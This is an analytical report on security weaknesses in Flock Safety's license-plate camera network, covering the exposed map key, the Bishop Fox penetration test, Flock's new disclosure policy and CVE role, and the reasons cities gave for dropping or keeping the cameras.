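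The hackers did not break into Flock's cloud remotely, according to TechSpot, and none of the published findings suggests that they reached it through the camera. Fox Business asked a former Secret Service cybercrime expert, whose view, as Sinkewicz summarizes it, is that the cloud network "was not breached." The version of the article published by the Washington station Fox 5 DC, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026), says more cautiously that the incident "does not appear to have compromised" the wider cloud. This wording is better because only Flock has the server records that could rule out an intrusion.

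Castaldo went further, writing that "bad actors were never able to access the cloud environment" through any of these older cameras. This claims that access was impossible, not only that it never happened, and the stolen camera neither proves nor disproves it. Lee found a credential for Flock's servers written into the camera's software but did not test it, because using it without Flock's permission would be illegal.

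The stolen camera held only a few days or weeks of traffic on one road, while a single city's records in Flock's cloud may be open to many users. Cox writes that WIRED found more than 2,000 organizations, including colleges, airports and the inspector general of a federal agency that manages government buildings, could search the records of Alpharetta, Georgia. But the breach has already affected the people who drove past the stolen camera, and Flock can't retrieve those recordings by fixing its remaining cameras.

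## The exposed map key and the published device locations

About a week after stegan0gram's files appeared, cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael published an online map of roughly 300,000 Flock devices. He had copied the locations from Flock's records in late 2025, using a key the company had left readable on a public website. The key gave access to device records for customers across the country, while the stolen camera held recordings from one road.

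### How a web map gets its data

When a web page shows a map, the visitor's browser usually fetches the streets from a mapping company's servers, along with any points the site's owner wants to display, such as cameras. Each request includes a key that the mapping company uses to identify the account and decide what data to release. The page has to give the browser this key, so anyone who looks at the page's code can read it.

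This is normal, and mostly harmless if the key only gives access to street maps. It becomes a security problem if the same key also gives access to private data in the owner's account. Developers can prevent this by giving the public page a key with narrow permissions, or by keeping the key on the company's own server, which checks each user's login before fetching anything. They can easily get this wrong, for example by using one default key during development and leaving it in the finished code.

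Flock kept its device records on ArcGIS, a commercial mapping platform. According to Carscoops' *Researcher Maps 300,000 Flock Devices, Then Flock Tries To Take It Down*, Michael found an access token, which is a kind of key, on a public Flock website and used it to get device locations from ArcGIS without logging in. The credentials that Gaines found in Flock's apps in 2025 were a similar mistake, but their catalog entries didn't show what an outsider could do with them.

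### From the first email to the lawyers' letter

Michael emailed Flock on November 13, 2025, and followed up twice, according to *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), an analysis by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras. He says he got only one reply, in which Flock said it was assessing the report internally. He downloaded the records in December and published a technical account of the flaw in January 2026.

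Flock told customers in a notice that it had "validated the finding, eliminated the vulnerability, and closed the issue in December 2025." Michael posted the notice, and van Pelt quotes it at length. The two accounts are consistent, and they imply that the key still worked at least two and a half weeks after Michael's first email, since he used it in December.

According to Flock's notice, the map went online on Tuesday, September 22. Press reports give the date as September 23, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the company. The site may have been reachable a day before Michael announced it. Flock called him a "malicious actor" who had unlawfully taken and kept the data, and said it had notified law enforcement. On September 25, its lawyers sent him a demand letter accusing him of using the key to obtain confidential information belonging to Flock and its customers, and of later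 publishing it.

The letter dates Michael's use of the key to November 2025, not December. Both dates could be right, because he would have had to try the key before reporting it. A few requests are enough to show that a key works, but Michael copied more than 300,000 records, apparently after telling Flock that the key was a security flaw. This is the weakest part of his position, since he can hardly have believed that Flock meant to leave the records open.

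### Whether Flock noticed the download

According to van Pelt, Michael told The Intercept that Flock either knew about the download and kept quiet or never detected it. Flock's notice suggests that it never detected the download. In the notice, the company said there was "no indication of unauthorized access to data" when it closed the issue, and that the access became apparent only when the map appeared. Van Pelt infers that Flock either didn't check for earlier use of the key or checked and missed it.

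Flock may have missed Michael's requests because they looked like ordinary map traffic, if every visitor's browser sent the same key. But a copy of the entire device list is much larger than what someone looking at a map would load, so Flock should have noticed it in the mapping company's logs if it could see them. Van Pelt finds some irony in Flock's possible lack of access, because police agencies have the same difficulty checking logs that Flock holds for them.

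If Flock saw no sign of a download, it had no breach to announce in December 2025, but the key had still been exposed. The notice omits how long the key had been readable before Michael reported it, and someone else could have copied the same records earlier without telling anyone. Flock's customers appear to have learned of the key only after Michael published his map, ten months after he reported it. On the day Flock says the map appeared, the company summarized a penetration test that began in January. It said that no outsider had accessed customer data "as a result of this testing," which doesn't cover a download made the month before the test began.

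The notice and the demand letter also differ on what Michael accessed. The notice says he took the data from a "third party map service," while the lawyers say he accessed "Flock's system." Both could be accurate if the records sat in Flock's account with the mapping company. But Flock can't easily use the first description to say that its cloud hasn't been hacked and the second to accuse Michael of breaking in.

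### What Michael took and what he might have reached

According to Flock's notice, the data covered the name, location and type of each device, and included no plate images, video or CJIS data. Nothing in the published records contradicts this, but they also show whether each device is in service, planned or retired, which the notice doesn't mention. The device names typically include a street address, according to *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026), the Intercept article that first reported on the map.

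An intruder may have been able to reach more than Michael took. In a separate report, which van Pelt summarizes, Michael described an earlier default key that Flock had written into 53 public files. He said it opened the same camera data and also listed access to 50 private map items behind FlockOS, Flock's software for police. According to his reading of Flock's code, the map built on those items showed the live locations of emergency incidents and carried credentials for reading call transcripts. If an outsider could have opened those items, the exposure would have been much worse than that of a list of poles, because a criminal could have watched where an emergency was happening while police were on their way.

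It is very uncertain whether the key could open all 50 items. Flock has confirmed that Michael reported one exposed map key in November 2025, but its notice mentions neither the 53 files nor the 50 items, and no independent tester appears to have confirmed either number. A list of permissions shows what a key should be able to open, but a further check may still block access. Michael also inferred what the items contained from code, which is weaker evidence than seeing the data. The 53 files contained copies of the same key, so they did not provide 53 different ways in, though a key repeated that often suggests that nobody at Flock was checking finished code for secrets.

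Flock could clear up most of this uncertainty without helping an attacker by disclosing what kinds of data each key gave access to, when it disabled each key, and whether the mapping company's logs show anyone else using them.

### How many cameras Flock has

Mazurov reported that the map showed more than 170,000 cameras and more than 130,000 other devices. Flock had told reporters that summer that it operated more than 120,000 cameras, and Mazurov concluded that the network was bigger than the company had said.

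DeFlock The USA examined the dataset, which lists a status for each device, and found that devices not in use account for most of the gap.

| Status in Flock's records, December 2025 | Plate readers | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 123,638 | 214,073 |
| Planned | 41,281 | 83,427 |
| Retired | 18,939 | 38,190 |
| Unknown | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 183,858 | 335,701 |

The planned and retired plate readers add up to 60,220, which is more than the gap. The number in service is within 4,000 of Flock's public figure. This conclusion is more credible because it comes from opponents of the company, who had reason to prefer the larger number. The site warned other campaigners that repeating the inflated figure to a city council would give Flock "an easy rebuttal."

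The records date from December 2025, but Flock gave its figure of "more than 120,000" the following summer, so the two match less closely than they appear to. If Flock had installed even half of the planned readers by then and retired none, it would have had about 144,000, making its figure true but a considerable understatement. The data therefore supports Flock's figure for the end of 2025 but is weak evidence of the network's size today.

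Some of the confusion also comes from what counts as a "camera". According to Carscoops, Flock's figure covers only its plate-reader network. The records also list 13,231 Condors in service, which would bring the total to nearly 137,000. The 60 or more Condors that strangers could watch in December 2025 were about one in 220 of those in service.

The remaining devices in service include 34,031 listed as Wing, a name Flock uses for connecting other companies' cameras, and 21,817 processing units. There are also 15,807 acoustic detectors, 725 units that let an operator speak to people on the street, and 84 drones and pieces of drone equipment. Mazurov's figure of 27,000 acoustic detectors probably includes planned and retired ones. DeFlock The USA argues that a council that debated cameras may never have learned that the same purchase included microphones.

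The site also treats the 83,427 planned devices as a pipeline equal to 39% of the network in service. That may be too strong, because a planned device could be either an order with a signed contract or a location a salesperson marked on a map, and the status doesn't show which.

### Six cameras in Arizona

The Intercept visited six random Arizona locations from the map, and Mazurov reports that there was a Flock camera at every one. This is good evidence that the coordinates are real, but Flock's notice is better evidence because the company itself called the data "accurate as of December 2025."

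The visits don't show how many cameras there are. Only about two-thirds of the plate-reader records were for devices in service that December. If Mazurov had picked at random from all the records, and only the devices in service were standing, the chance of finding all six would have been about 9%. More likely, Flock had since installed some of the planned cameras, or the six came from a part of the list with few planned or retired devices. Six visits in one state are too few to tell which explanation is right.

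### Harm and public interest

People could use the published locations to find cameras and destroy them. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* describes vandalism of Flock cameras as increasingly widespread and something of a meme. The police chief of Southold, New York, told Newsday that agencies around the country had reported damage like that in his town. Carscoops reported that posts urging people to target the cameras at Halloween had gone viral by August. A burglar could also use the map to plan a route that avoids the plate readers.

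For plate readers, though, Michael's map added little to what was already public. By late September 2026, volunteers had recorded 115,062 active Flock readers by looking for them from the street. DeFlock The USA puts this at 93% of the number in service, though the true share may be lower if Flock has added cameras since December. Anyone who wanted to smash a nearby camera could already find one. Knowing a reader's model also doesn't help much with the hardware attacks of 2025, because about 96% of the readers in service are standard Falcons.

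The case against publication is stronger for the other devices. Acoustic detectors and processing units are harder to recognize from the street, and volunteers have mapped them less thoroughly. Some device names also point to sensitive sites. One entry describes a pilot camera at the FBI's headquarters in Washington, and others list devices at detention facilities. A private business that bought a camera may not have expected its name or address to appear in a searchable table.

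Michael defends publishing on national security grounds. He told Mazurov that foreign governments no longer need to send spies, because they can watch where soldiers, federal agents and politicians drive. To do that, they would need access to the cameras or their records, which his map doesn't provide. If he is right about the threat, a list of every camera's location would also be somewhat useful to those governments.

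The better argument for publishing the locations is that residents have an interest in knowing which devices are monitoring them and usually have no official way to find out. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation article *Flock's Enforcer Moves To Scrub Map Exposing Its 300,000-Device Network* (Kresak, 2026) said that surveillance companies are often secretive about where their devices are and that police often help them. The records also let outsiders check Flock's public camera count for the first time, and they largely supported it.

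Michael could have served much of this interest with less risk by publishing totals for each town and type of device, and leaving out the exact positions of devices that weren't visible from the street. A resident who wants to know whether a camera points at their driveway would still need its precise location. The volunteers' map already provides that for most plate readers. DeFlock The USA says it will not add Michael's data to the map, because the map's value depends on people having seen each camera in person.

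### The effort to take the map down

Flock told customers it was taking "all available measures" to get the website removed. The first known step was a trademark complaint on September 24 from Doppel, a security company that said it was acting for Flock. According to Carscoops, the complaint argued that Michael's use of the Flock Safety name could confuse customers. This argument was weak because the site prominently stated that it was independent and not endorsed by Flock. The argument also didn't address how Michael got the data or whether publishing it was dangerous.

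Flock had tried something similar in January 2025, when it demanded that the volunteer mapping project DeFlock stop using that name. The company said it did "not object to the free dissemination of truthful information" (Flock Safety, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group representing the project's creator, Will Freeman, rejected the demand on First Amendment grounds (EFF, *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand*, 2025), and DeFlock kept its name and map.

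Flock's campaign against van Pelt's site also began with trademark claims. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations with no Evidence* reproduces van Pelt's reply to a web host. In it, van Pelt says the complainant first alleged phishing and trademark infringement, then switched to public safety and intellectual property. 404 Media found that Flock claimed the site put police officers in danger.

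Michael has a weaker defense than DeFlock or van Pelt. DeFlock's volunteers looked at poles from the street and van Pelt used records that police had handed over, but Michael copied his data from an account that Flock had not meant him to access. The demand letter of September 25 focuses on that copying, which makes it a more serious legal threat than the trademark complaint. It helps his case that he did not have to get past a login and that Flock's own website gave the key to every visitor. But he had already reported the key as a flaw, and he kept the data for nine months. A court could reasonably side with either party on whether his access was unlawful, and might treat the copying and the publishing as separate questions.

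By September 28 the site was offline. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* that Flock forced the closure and that the Internet Archive had preserved a copy. The takedown made the map harder to find, but the locations were still public. There is no public sign that Flock had sued Michael by early December 2026, or of what the police did with the company's report.

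## The outside security test and new rules for reporting flaws

Outsiders working without Flock's permission had found most of the weaknesses that were public by September 2026, but Flock was also paying specialists to look for more. Flock Safety (2026) announced on February 2 that the security firm Bishop Fox would test all of Flock's hardware and software, and promised to communicate the results "transparently." The testing had already begun on January 12, and it ended on March 27. Chris Castaldo, Flock's security chief, published a summary on September 22.

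### What Bishop Fox examined

Castaldo writes that the testers examined Flock's plate readers, pan-tilt-zoom cameras, gunshot detectors and Compute Box. They also tested four software products, including the one that sends drones to emergency calls, along with the phone apps, the cloud systems at Amazon Web Services and all of Flock's source code. The list omits camera trailers and covers only the drones' software, so the test may have been slightly narrower than announced.

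Flock let Bishop Fox's testers read its code and see how its systems fit together. Gaines had to work this out from second-hand devices and couldn't legally probe Flock's servers, so the testers had a much better chance of finding flaws in the cloud. But eleven weeks is fairly short for so many products, and Castaldo doesn't say how many people worked on the test.

### Thirty-six findings

Bishop Fox reported 36 issues. By September 22, Flock had fixed 24 of them and Bishop Fox had confirmed the fixes. The table uses Castaldo's breakdown.

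| Severity | Findings | Fixed, according to Flock | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 | 2 partly fixed, 1 that Flock has decided to live with |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No rating given | 8 | Not stated | Not stated |

The findings with a severity rating add up to 28. The other eight are probably minor observations, which testers often report without a rating. The fixes in the breakdown add up to 25, one more than the confirmed total, perhaps because Bishop Fox had not yet rechecked one of them.

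Castaldo doesn't say which products the critical and high findings concerned. Van Pelt calls the two critical ones "cloud security holes" but gives no source. If van Pelt is right, these two may have been more serious than anything Gaines or Jordan found, because the cloud holds every customer's records. Since Flock has fixed both critical flaws, it could probably name the affected products without helping an attacker.

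Castaldo also doesn't say how quickly Flock made the fixes. Nearly six months passed between the end of the test and the summary, and a critical flaw fixed in a week would have been much less dangerous than one left open all summer. The FBI's rules for police data may allow as little as 15 days to fix the most serious flaws.

Flock has accepted one finding, the old operating system on its first-generation Falcon plate readers. The company considered replacing the hardware but concluded that it could keep patching the software instead. Castaldo had written in February that every flaw Bishop Fox found would be "eliminated before it can be exploited by an actual threat," but Flock has not eliminated this one. The summary rates the finding medium and describes it as the same general issue that a researcher identified in 2025. In March, Castaldo had called that researcher's findings "all of low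 severity."

An outside attacker could use the two partly fixed flaws only after getting inside Flock's systems, according to Castaldo. That lowers the risk, but a stolen employee password might be enough to get inside.

### What a penetration test can prove

A penetration test can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, and a retest can show that the same attack no longer works. Neither can prove that a system has no other flaws, since the testers may have run out of time or looked in the wrong place. Before the results were in, Castaldo wrote that a clean report becomes outdated "the moment the next release ships."

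A retest also doesn't show that a fix has reached every device. Bishop Fox may have confirmed the new startup checks on a few plate readers in a laboratory, but Flock has more than 120,000 in the field. Flock could publish the share of cameras that have installed the update.

The test could have shown whether someone who controls one camera can get into other cameras or Flock's cloud, because both were in scope and Bishop Fox had permission to try. Castaldo doesn't say whether Bishop Fox's testers tried this. If they tried and failed, that would be the best evidence so far for Flock's claim that a hacked camera can't be used to get into the rest of the network.

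The test might also show whether a thief can still read the video stored on an updated plate reader despite the new startup checks. Bishop Fox could check this by removing a memory chip and reading it directly. In February, Castaldo listed this technique, called "chip-off extraction," among those he expected a testing firm to know.

Castaldo argues that Bishop Fox has "no incentive to produce favorable results" because its reputation depends on its rigor. This is mostly persuasive, since a firm trying to please its client would be unlikely to report nine serious flaws. But Flock chose the firm, agreed on the scope of the test with it, and controls what the public learns under a contract that includes a nondisclosure agreement. Flock has been less welcoming to testers it didn't hire. In 2024 IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, complained that Flock had blocked it from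 buying products even at full price. IPVM was mainly interested in how well the cameras read plates, but Flock would presumably have refused to sell one to a security researcher too.

### A report for customers only

In August, Langley promised that Flock would publish Bishop Fox's "summary of findings" along with its own fixes. In September, the public got a blog post by Castaldo. Customers can download the full report and the retest report, and Castaldo offered webinars where they could ask questions.

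Flock has a good reason not to publish the full report, which probably explains how to exploit flaws that the company hasn't finished fixing. Criminals could use those instructions. Other companies reveal less than Flock did. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), which covers one of its products, contains no details of any findings.

Some software makers reveal more. *Kea and Stork Projects Audited*, from the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), describes an outside audit of ISC's network software. It lists which parts of the Stork program the auditors examined and reports seven potential vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. ISC's software is open source, so secrecy would have protected it less than it protects Flock's. Still, Flock could have listed the product, the type of flaw and the date of the fix for each of the 33 findings that it doesn't describe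 as open, or at least for the 24 with confirmed fixes.

Because the report isn't public, outside specialists can't check Flock's summary against it. A large city may have security staff who can judge the findings, but a police department with ten officers probably doesn't and might have relied on independent researchers to explain them. Residents, whose movements are in the data, also have to take the company's word for the results.

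### How long the flaws had existed

Van Pelt argues that Bishop Fox's nine most serious findings almost certainly predate the test, because that many flaws "do not appear in two months." If so, most or all of them existed in late 2025, when Joshua Michael was copying device locations with the exposed map key.

The first part of the argument is probably right. Penetration tests are meant to find flaws that already exist, and serious ones often go unnoticed for years. At least two of the 36 findings in Castaldo's summary were not new, since researchers had already publicly reported the old operating system and the flaw that the new startup checks fix. He gives no severity for the second. A software update may have introduced one or two of the nine serious flaws during the winter, but all nine are unlikely to have been new.

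The overlap with Michael's download is weaker evidence than van Pelt implies. Michael used a key that gave access to map data, and nothing suggests that it let him exploit the flaws Bishop Fox found. Customers need to know how long each flaw was open and whether Flock searched its old logs for signs that anyone had used it. A penetration test doesn't normally include that search.

### Whether outsiders used them

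Castaldo's assurance that no outsider got in "as a result of this testing" covers only harm caused by the test itself. He also makes the stronger statement that none of the findings "resulted in any customer data or systems being accessed by anyone outside Flock."

The stolen plate reader is hard to reconcile with the stronger statement. In a notice on its Security Center website, Flock Safety confirmed that thieves had taken the camera from a law enforcement customer and that it was "susceptible to a vulnerability" that the 2026 test had flagged. The company said it couldn't verify claims about the data on the camera, but the hackers had recovered thousands of video clips. Flock doesn't say in the notice that the hackers used this flaw to recover the clips. Castaldo comes closer to saying so in his summary, when he describes the flaw that the new startup checks fix.

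Flock might argue that pictures still on a camera aren't "customer data," since at least one version of its contract excludes raw footage from that term. Or Castaldo may have meant only that no outsider learned of the flaws from Bishop Fox's work. Either reading would make his statement technically true, but few city officials would understand it that way.

How much of this Flock could have prevented depends on when the hackers took the camera. If they took it after March, Flock already knew about the flaw and hadn't yet fixed it on that device. If they took it earlier, the test came too late to help. Neither Flock nor the hackers appear to have given a date.

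There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the cloud flaws Bishop Fox found. However, Castaldo doesn't describe how Flock checked for this, and the company had already missed Michael's download of its device records.

### The disclosure policy of August 2026

Flock published a new vulnerability disclosure policy in August 2026. Langley called it a "safe, credited path" for researchers to report flaws by email and then disclose their work. The promise of credit addresses an old complaint about how Flock treated Gaines.

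The policy forbids researchers from testing cameras or systems that customers are using, according to Kapko. It also forbids physical attacks, access to police data, attempts to knock a service offline, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Most of these restrictions are common. Testing a camera in use could disrupt it when police need it.

But few of the flaws outsiders had reported by then would have been easy to find under these rules. Gaines and Jordan took control of cameras by handling them, which may count as a physical attack even on a device the researcher has bought. The Condors that streamed to the open internet were filming real streets, so watching them would probably count as testing a live deployment. Researchers also have no obvious way to get a camera with Flock's approval, because the company normally keeps ownership of its equipment. They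 can still study the phone apps and public web pages, where Gaines and Michael found exposed credentials.

Flock can accept a report from someone who broke the rules, and in September it invited the thieves who took the plate reader to submit their findings. But a researcher who breaks the rules can't count on the safety Langley promised. Zach Edwards, a security and privacy researcher, told Kapko that he expects some people to keep publishing Flock's flaws without contacting the company first.

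Flock also doesn't pay for reports. As recently as March, the company described a bug bounty program that offered "cash compensation," but Kapko found in October that it no longer ran a paid program. It isn't clear when or why this changed. Researchers who want recognition may not mind, but weeks of unpaid work is a lot to ask, especially when criminals may pay for the same information.

The most contentious part of the policy lets Flock withhold publication if it decides disclosure would put police or the public at risk. A short delay while a company prepares a fix is normal and protects people. But Flock could use this wording much more broadly, because almost any flaw in a police camera might help someone avoid the police. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned that the provision could lead Flock to abuse its control over CVE entries unless the company commits to timely and accurate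 disclosure.

### What a CVE Numbering Authority can do

Flock became a CVE Numbering Authority in October 2026. It can now number flaws in its products, write the descriptions and set the severity scores instead of submitting the flaws to MITRE. The CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024) explains that this authority covers only products within an agreed scope.

Flock can also decide that a reported problem isn't a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project became a numbering authority in 2024, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that "it is we who decides" whether an issue gets an entry. He considers this an improvement because outsiders had previously registered "bogus" flaws in curl. The project has since published 57 entries, so a software maker with this power doesn't necessarily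 use it to hide problems.

Membership is a poor measure of how secure a company's products are. More than 550 organizations belong to the program, and SecurityInfoWatch reports that they include IQSIGHT, a camera maker formerly part of Bosch.

In a statement that Kapko quotes, Castaldo said the new role lets Flock respond to researchers faster, avoid duplicate or conflicting entries, and give customers "a single, trusted source" of security information. The 2025 entries give his claim some support. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59408* (2025) describes the missing startup checks on the Compute Box but lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a," so a city that used software to search the catalog for its own equipment could easily miss it. Flock knows which versions have each flaw and could fill in those fields correctly.

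Moussouris agrees that makers are well placed to do this work if people can trust them to keep accurate records. She worries that an inexperienced company may misjudge a flaw or play it down. Edwards said more bluntly that such companies are "essentially grading their own homework." He also predicted that Flock would "screw it up in some epic way," which is a judgment of its reputation rather than evidence about its work as a numbering authority.

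Both have grounds for doubt because Flock dismissed its first reported flaws as "not material." Outside scorers can rate a flaw higher than Flock does, but only if the flaw has an entry, so the greater risk is that Flock decides not to publish one.

### No advisories so far

Flock has set up a web page for security advisories and will publish all newly discovered and confirmed vulnerabilities there, Kapko reports. On October 3, van Pelt found only a notice on the page that Flock "has not yet published a security advisory under this policy." Flock appears to have published no advisories and issued no CVE entries between then and early December.

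This is only weak evidence that Flock is hiding flaws. The company had been a numbering authority for less than two months and was still building its team. Flock Safety's *Staff Security Engineer, PSIRT* is an undated job advertisement for someone to set up and lead its vulnerability response, including the "newly established CNA." Flock may also believe that its promise doesn't cover Bishop Fox's findings, which predate the policy. Companies often don't issue CVE entries for flaws in their own cloud services, because customers have nothing to install.

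That reasoning is less convincing for cameras, even though Flock updates them itself, because police departments need to know whether the devices on their streets are still vulnerable. The missing startup checks on older plate readers would be an obvious first entry. Flock has confirmed the flaw, announced a fix and told customers that the update installs automatically. An advisory could also list the affected models and the firmware version that fixes the flaw, so departments could ask Flock whether each of their cameras is running that version.

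## How police, cities and lawmakers responded

Cities and police departments that dropped or paused Flock in 2026 cited privacy, data sharing or improper searches more often than security flaws. A few police departments did react to the security flaws, including some that had previously defended the cameras.

### Police who questioned Flock's security

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on September 8 that Abington Township, near Philadelphia, was trying to leave its agreement with Flock early, according to its police chief, Patrick Molloy. He cited breach of contract over data leaks. The township's commissioners had approved a contract on August 27 for replacement cameras from Axon, a rival supplier. Township police said Flock's cameras had helped solve crimes but had also brought unexpected data security problems.

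Abington acted before hackers published the stolen camera's files or Joshua Michael published his map, so it must have been reacting to something earlier, possibly the open Condors or the stolen passwords. "Data leaks" might also mean that outside agencies had searched the township's records, which would be a data-sharing problem rather than a break-in. If the dispute reaches court, a judge may have to decide whether Flock's security fell short of what its contract promised, and other customers could use the ruling.

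Sheriff Darren Weekly of Douglas County, Colorado, who also switched to Axon, had said that the open Condor camera in his county shook his confidence in Flock. In Connecticut, Ledyard police raised concerns about the cameras after a security incident, according to NBC Connecticut. *How opposition to Flock cameras took flight in CT* (Pazniokas, 2026) reports that Ledyard is one of at least six Connecticut towns that ended or suspended their use of plate readers in 2026. Security may have contributed to Ledyard's decision, but residents across the state also objected to the cameras on privacy grounds.

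Milford's police chief, Keith Mello, asked Flock pointed questions after a breach, and internal documents show how the company responded, according to DeFlock The USA's *Milford Breach Shows Why ALPR Security Answers Matter* (2026). The article, which credits NBC Connecticut, gives neither the questions nor the answers, so it doesn't show whether Flock satisfied him. The questions still matter because Mello had spent the summer defending the cameras. Milford is also on Pazniokas's list of towns that ended or suspended their use.

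Other departments said little about how they judge Flock's security. After the Condor exposure, WPTV asked police in Vero Beach, Florida, how they vet the company's cybersecurity. The department said a camera costs $3,000 but didn't answer the question.

### Police who defended the cameras

Police who defended Flock mostly pointed to crimes it had helped them solve. Milford police said the cameras helped them make an arrest in a home-invasion murder in June (DeVellis, 2026, *'People are very concerned.' Lawmakers call for pause on Flock cameras*). In September they also said traffic cameras and plate readers were essential to their own safety (Dunavin, 2026, *Milford police say they need traffic cameras for their safety*). By then the city had slightly scaled back its use of the devices.

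In East Hampton, New York, a detective looking for a suspected shoplifter searched for "Red Jeep Trump bumper sticker" and found the license plate. The village police chief told The East Hampton Star that an officer reached the suspect's address within half an hour. The newspaper also warned its readers about the exposed Condors.

Flock claims much larger benefits. It told Axios that it had aided about a million police investigations in the previous year and helped find about 10,000 missing people, according to *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. "Aided" could mean identifying a killer or merely confirming something detectives already knew, so the first figure doesn't show how many cases would have gone unsolved without Flock. Austin, Texas, which ended its contract in June 2025, is a more useful example because it suggests what a city may lose by leaving. In May 2026, its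 mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly.

Some chiefs defended the system even after their own officers had allegedly abused it. "I stand by our use of technology," Milwaukee's police chief, Jeffrey Norman, told TMJ4 after prosecutors charged an officer. Hawley writes in *Why I Am Investigating Flock* that the officer allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times. About 600 Milwaukee officers can use the system, and someone could misuse any of their accounts or steal the password.

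Connecticut chiefs were more willing to change the rules. LJ Fusaro, police chief of the town of Groton, said police were working out how to stop officers from using the cameras for personal reasons, according to Connecticut Public's *CT police chiefs work to address camera enforcement concerns* (2026). Flock's legal chief, Dan Haley, told the television station News 12 that "no system is perfect" but that the company keeps trying to improve its compliance features.

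The cases police cite are good reasons to want plate readers, but they aren't evidence that Flock's are secure. A department can believe that the cameras solve murders and still insist that Flock fix the security weaknesses.

### Why cities left

The table shows the reasons officials gave in nine places. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) discusses Dayton, Oxnard and Renton, and Fortune (2026) reported on Tempe. The Pinal County sheriff gave his reasons to a Senate panel, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). Axios describes Denver's decision, and Hawley describes St. Charles County's.

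| Place | What it did | Main reason given | Did a security flaw contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abington, Pennsylvania | Sought early exit, chose Axon | Data leaks | Probably |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Moved to Axon | Loss of trust in Flock | Partly |
| Oxnard, California | Suspended use | Out-of-state agencies could search its data | Arguably |
| Dayton, Ohio | Suspended use | Immigration searches by outside agencies | No sign of it |
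| Renton, Washington | Paused use | Privacy, after an outcry over immigration searches | No sign of it |
| Tempe, Arizona | Ended contract | Civil liberties | No sign of it |
| St. Charles County police, Missouri | Canceled contract | A civilian employee's personal searches | No sign of it |
| Pinal County, Arizona | Ended contract | Flock's answers about people visible in images | No sign of it |
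| Denver, Colorado | Ended contract, moved to Axon | Public backlash | Not clear |

Hackable cameras, exposed feeds or leaked data seem to have played a part in only two of the nine decisions. These places aren't a representative sample, but a September 2026 overview of federal legislation also suggests that security weaknesses played a small part. In *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says closer scrutiny of plate readers followed reports of their misuse.

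Dayton found that outside agencies had run more than 7,000 immigration-related searches of its Flock data, although city policy forbade that use. The city called the searches "egregious violations of policy" and set aside $30,000 to audit its search logs. Flock told Fortune that it has no contracts with federal immigration agencies and that customers control their own data.

An audit in Oxnard found that Flock had enabled a nationwide search without the police department's knowledge, even though the department's setting was "California only." The case is harder to classify because nobody had to break in and the people who got access were police. It is still a security problem, similar to the failure in Mountain View, because a control meant to keep outsiders away didn't work.

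The sharing problem in Windsor, Connecticut, was different because the software apparently worked as configured. Officials hadn't realized that a nationwide setting gave agencies across the country access to data from the town's 16 devices, according to Ban the Cams' *CT Town Adopts Flock Camera Policy After Privacy Concerns* (2026). In January the town council kept the cameras under a stricter policy, but Windsor later joined Ledyard, Milford, South Windsor, Killingworth and Newtown on Pazniokas's list.

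Milford residents' objections went well beyond security. Sarah Wood, who founded the local campaign against the cameras, complained at a meeting with Mello on August 20 that they were "treating all of us like we're suspects," CT Mirror reported.

### How many have left

The campaign group DeFlock counts governments that have ended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras. Axios reported that the group had recorded 23 cases between July and mid-August 2026. That total includes places that rejected a contract, so fewer than 23 customers had canceled. Even if all 23 had been police customers, they would be less than 0.5% of the 5,000 law enforcement agencies that Flock claimed as customers.

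The count also predates the stolen camera and the device map, so none of those 23 decisions could have responded to the September findings. Opposition was already broad by then. In Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, the city council voted unanimously in August to end its contract.

The cameras don't come down as soon as a city leaves Flock. Dayton's workers covered all 72 of the city's fixed plate readers with trash bags to reassure residents, although the readers were already inactive. Tempe's cameras stopped collecting data but were to stay in place until Flock removed them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that some cities had signed contracts without any legal or technical way to force Flock to shut the cameras down.

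That delay also creates a security risk, because someone can still steal an inactive camera from a pole and study its software, and may find old pictures if Flock hasn't erased them. A city that wants to avoid this risk would need a removal date in its contract and confirmation that Flock has wiped each device.

### Whether a new supplier helps

Denver, Abington and Douglas County replaced Flock with Axon. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that several other departments also switched from Flock to a competitor. Privacy campaigners worry that anger at Flock has let companies with very similar practices escape attention.

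Changing suppliers frees a town from Flock's particular mistakes, such as a video camera with no password on its control panel, but it doesn't show that the replacement is safer. Researchers and hackers have concentrated on Flock, partly because it is the largest and best-known company, so a competitor with fewer published flaws may simply have had fewer people looking for them.

Denver also adopted new rules on how long it keeps data and when it shares it with federal authorities. Shorter retention would reduce what an intruder could steal. The sharing rules address the immigration concern, but they wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen login or taking over a camera. To address the security concern, a city would need an independent test of Axon's devices and cloud, and the right to see the results.

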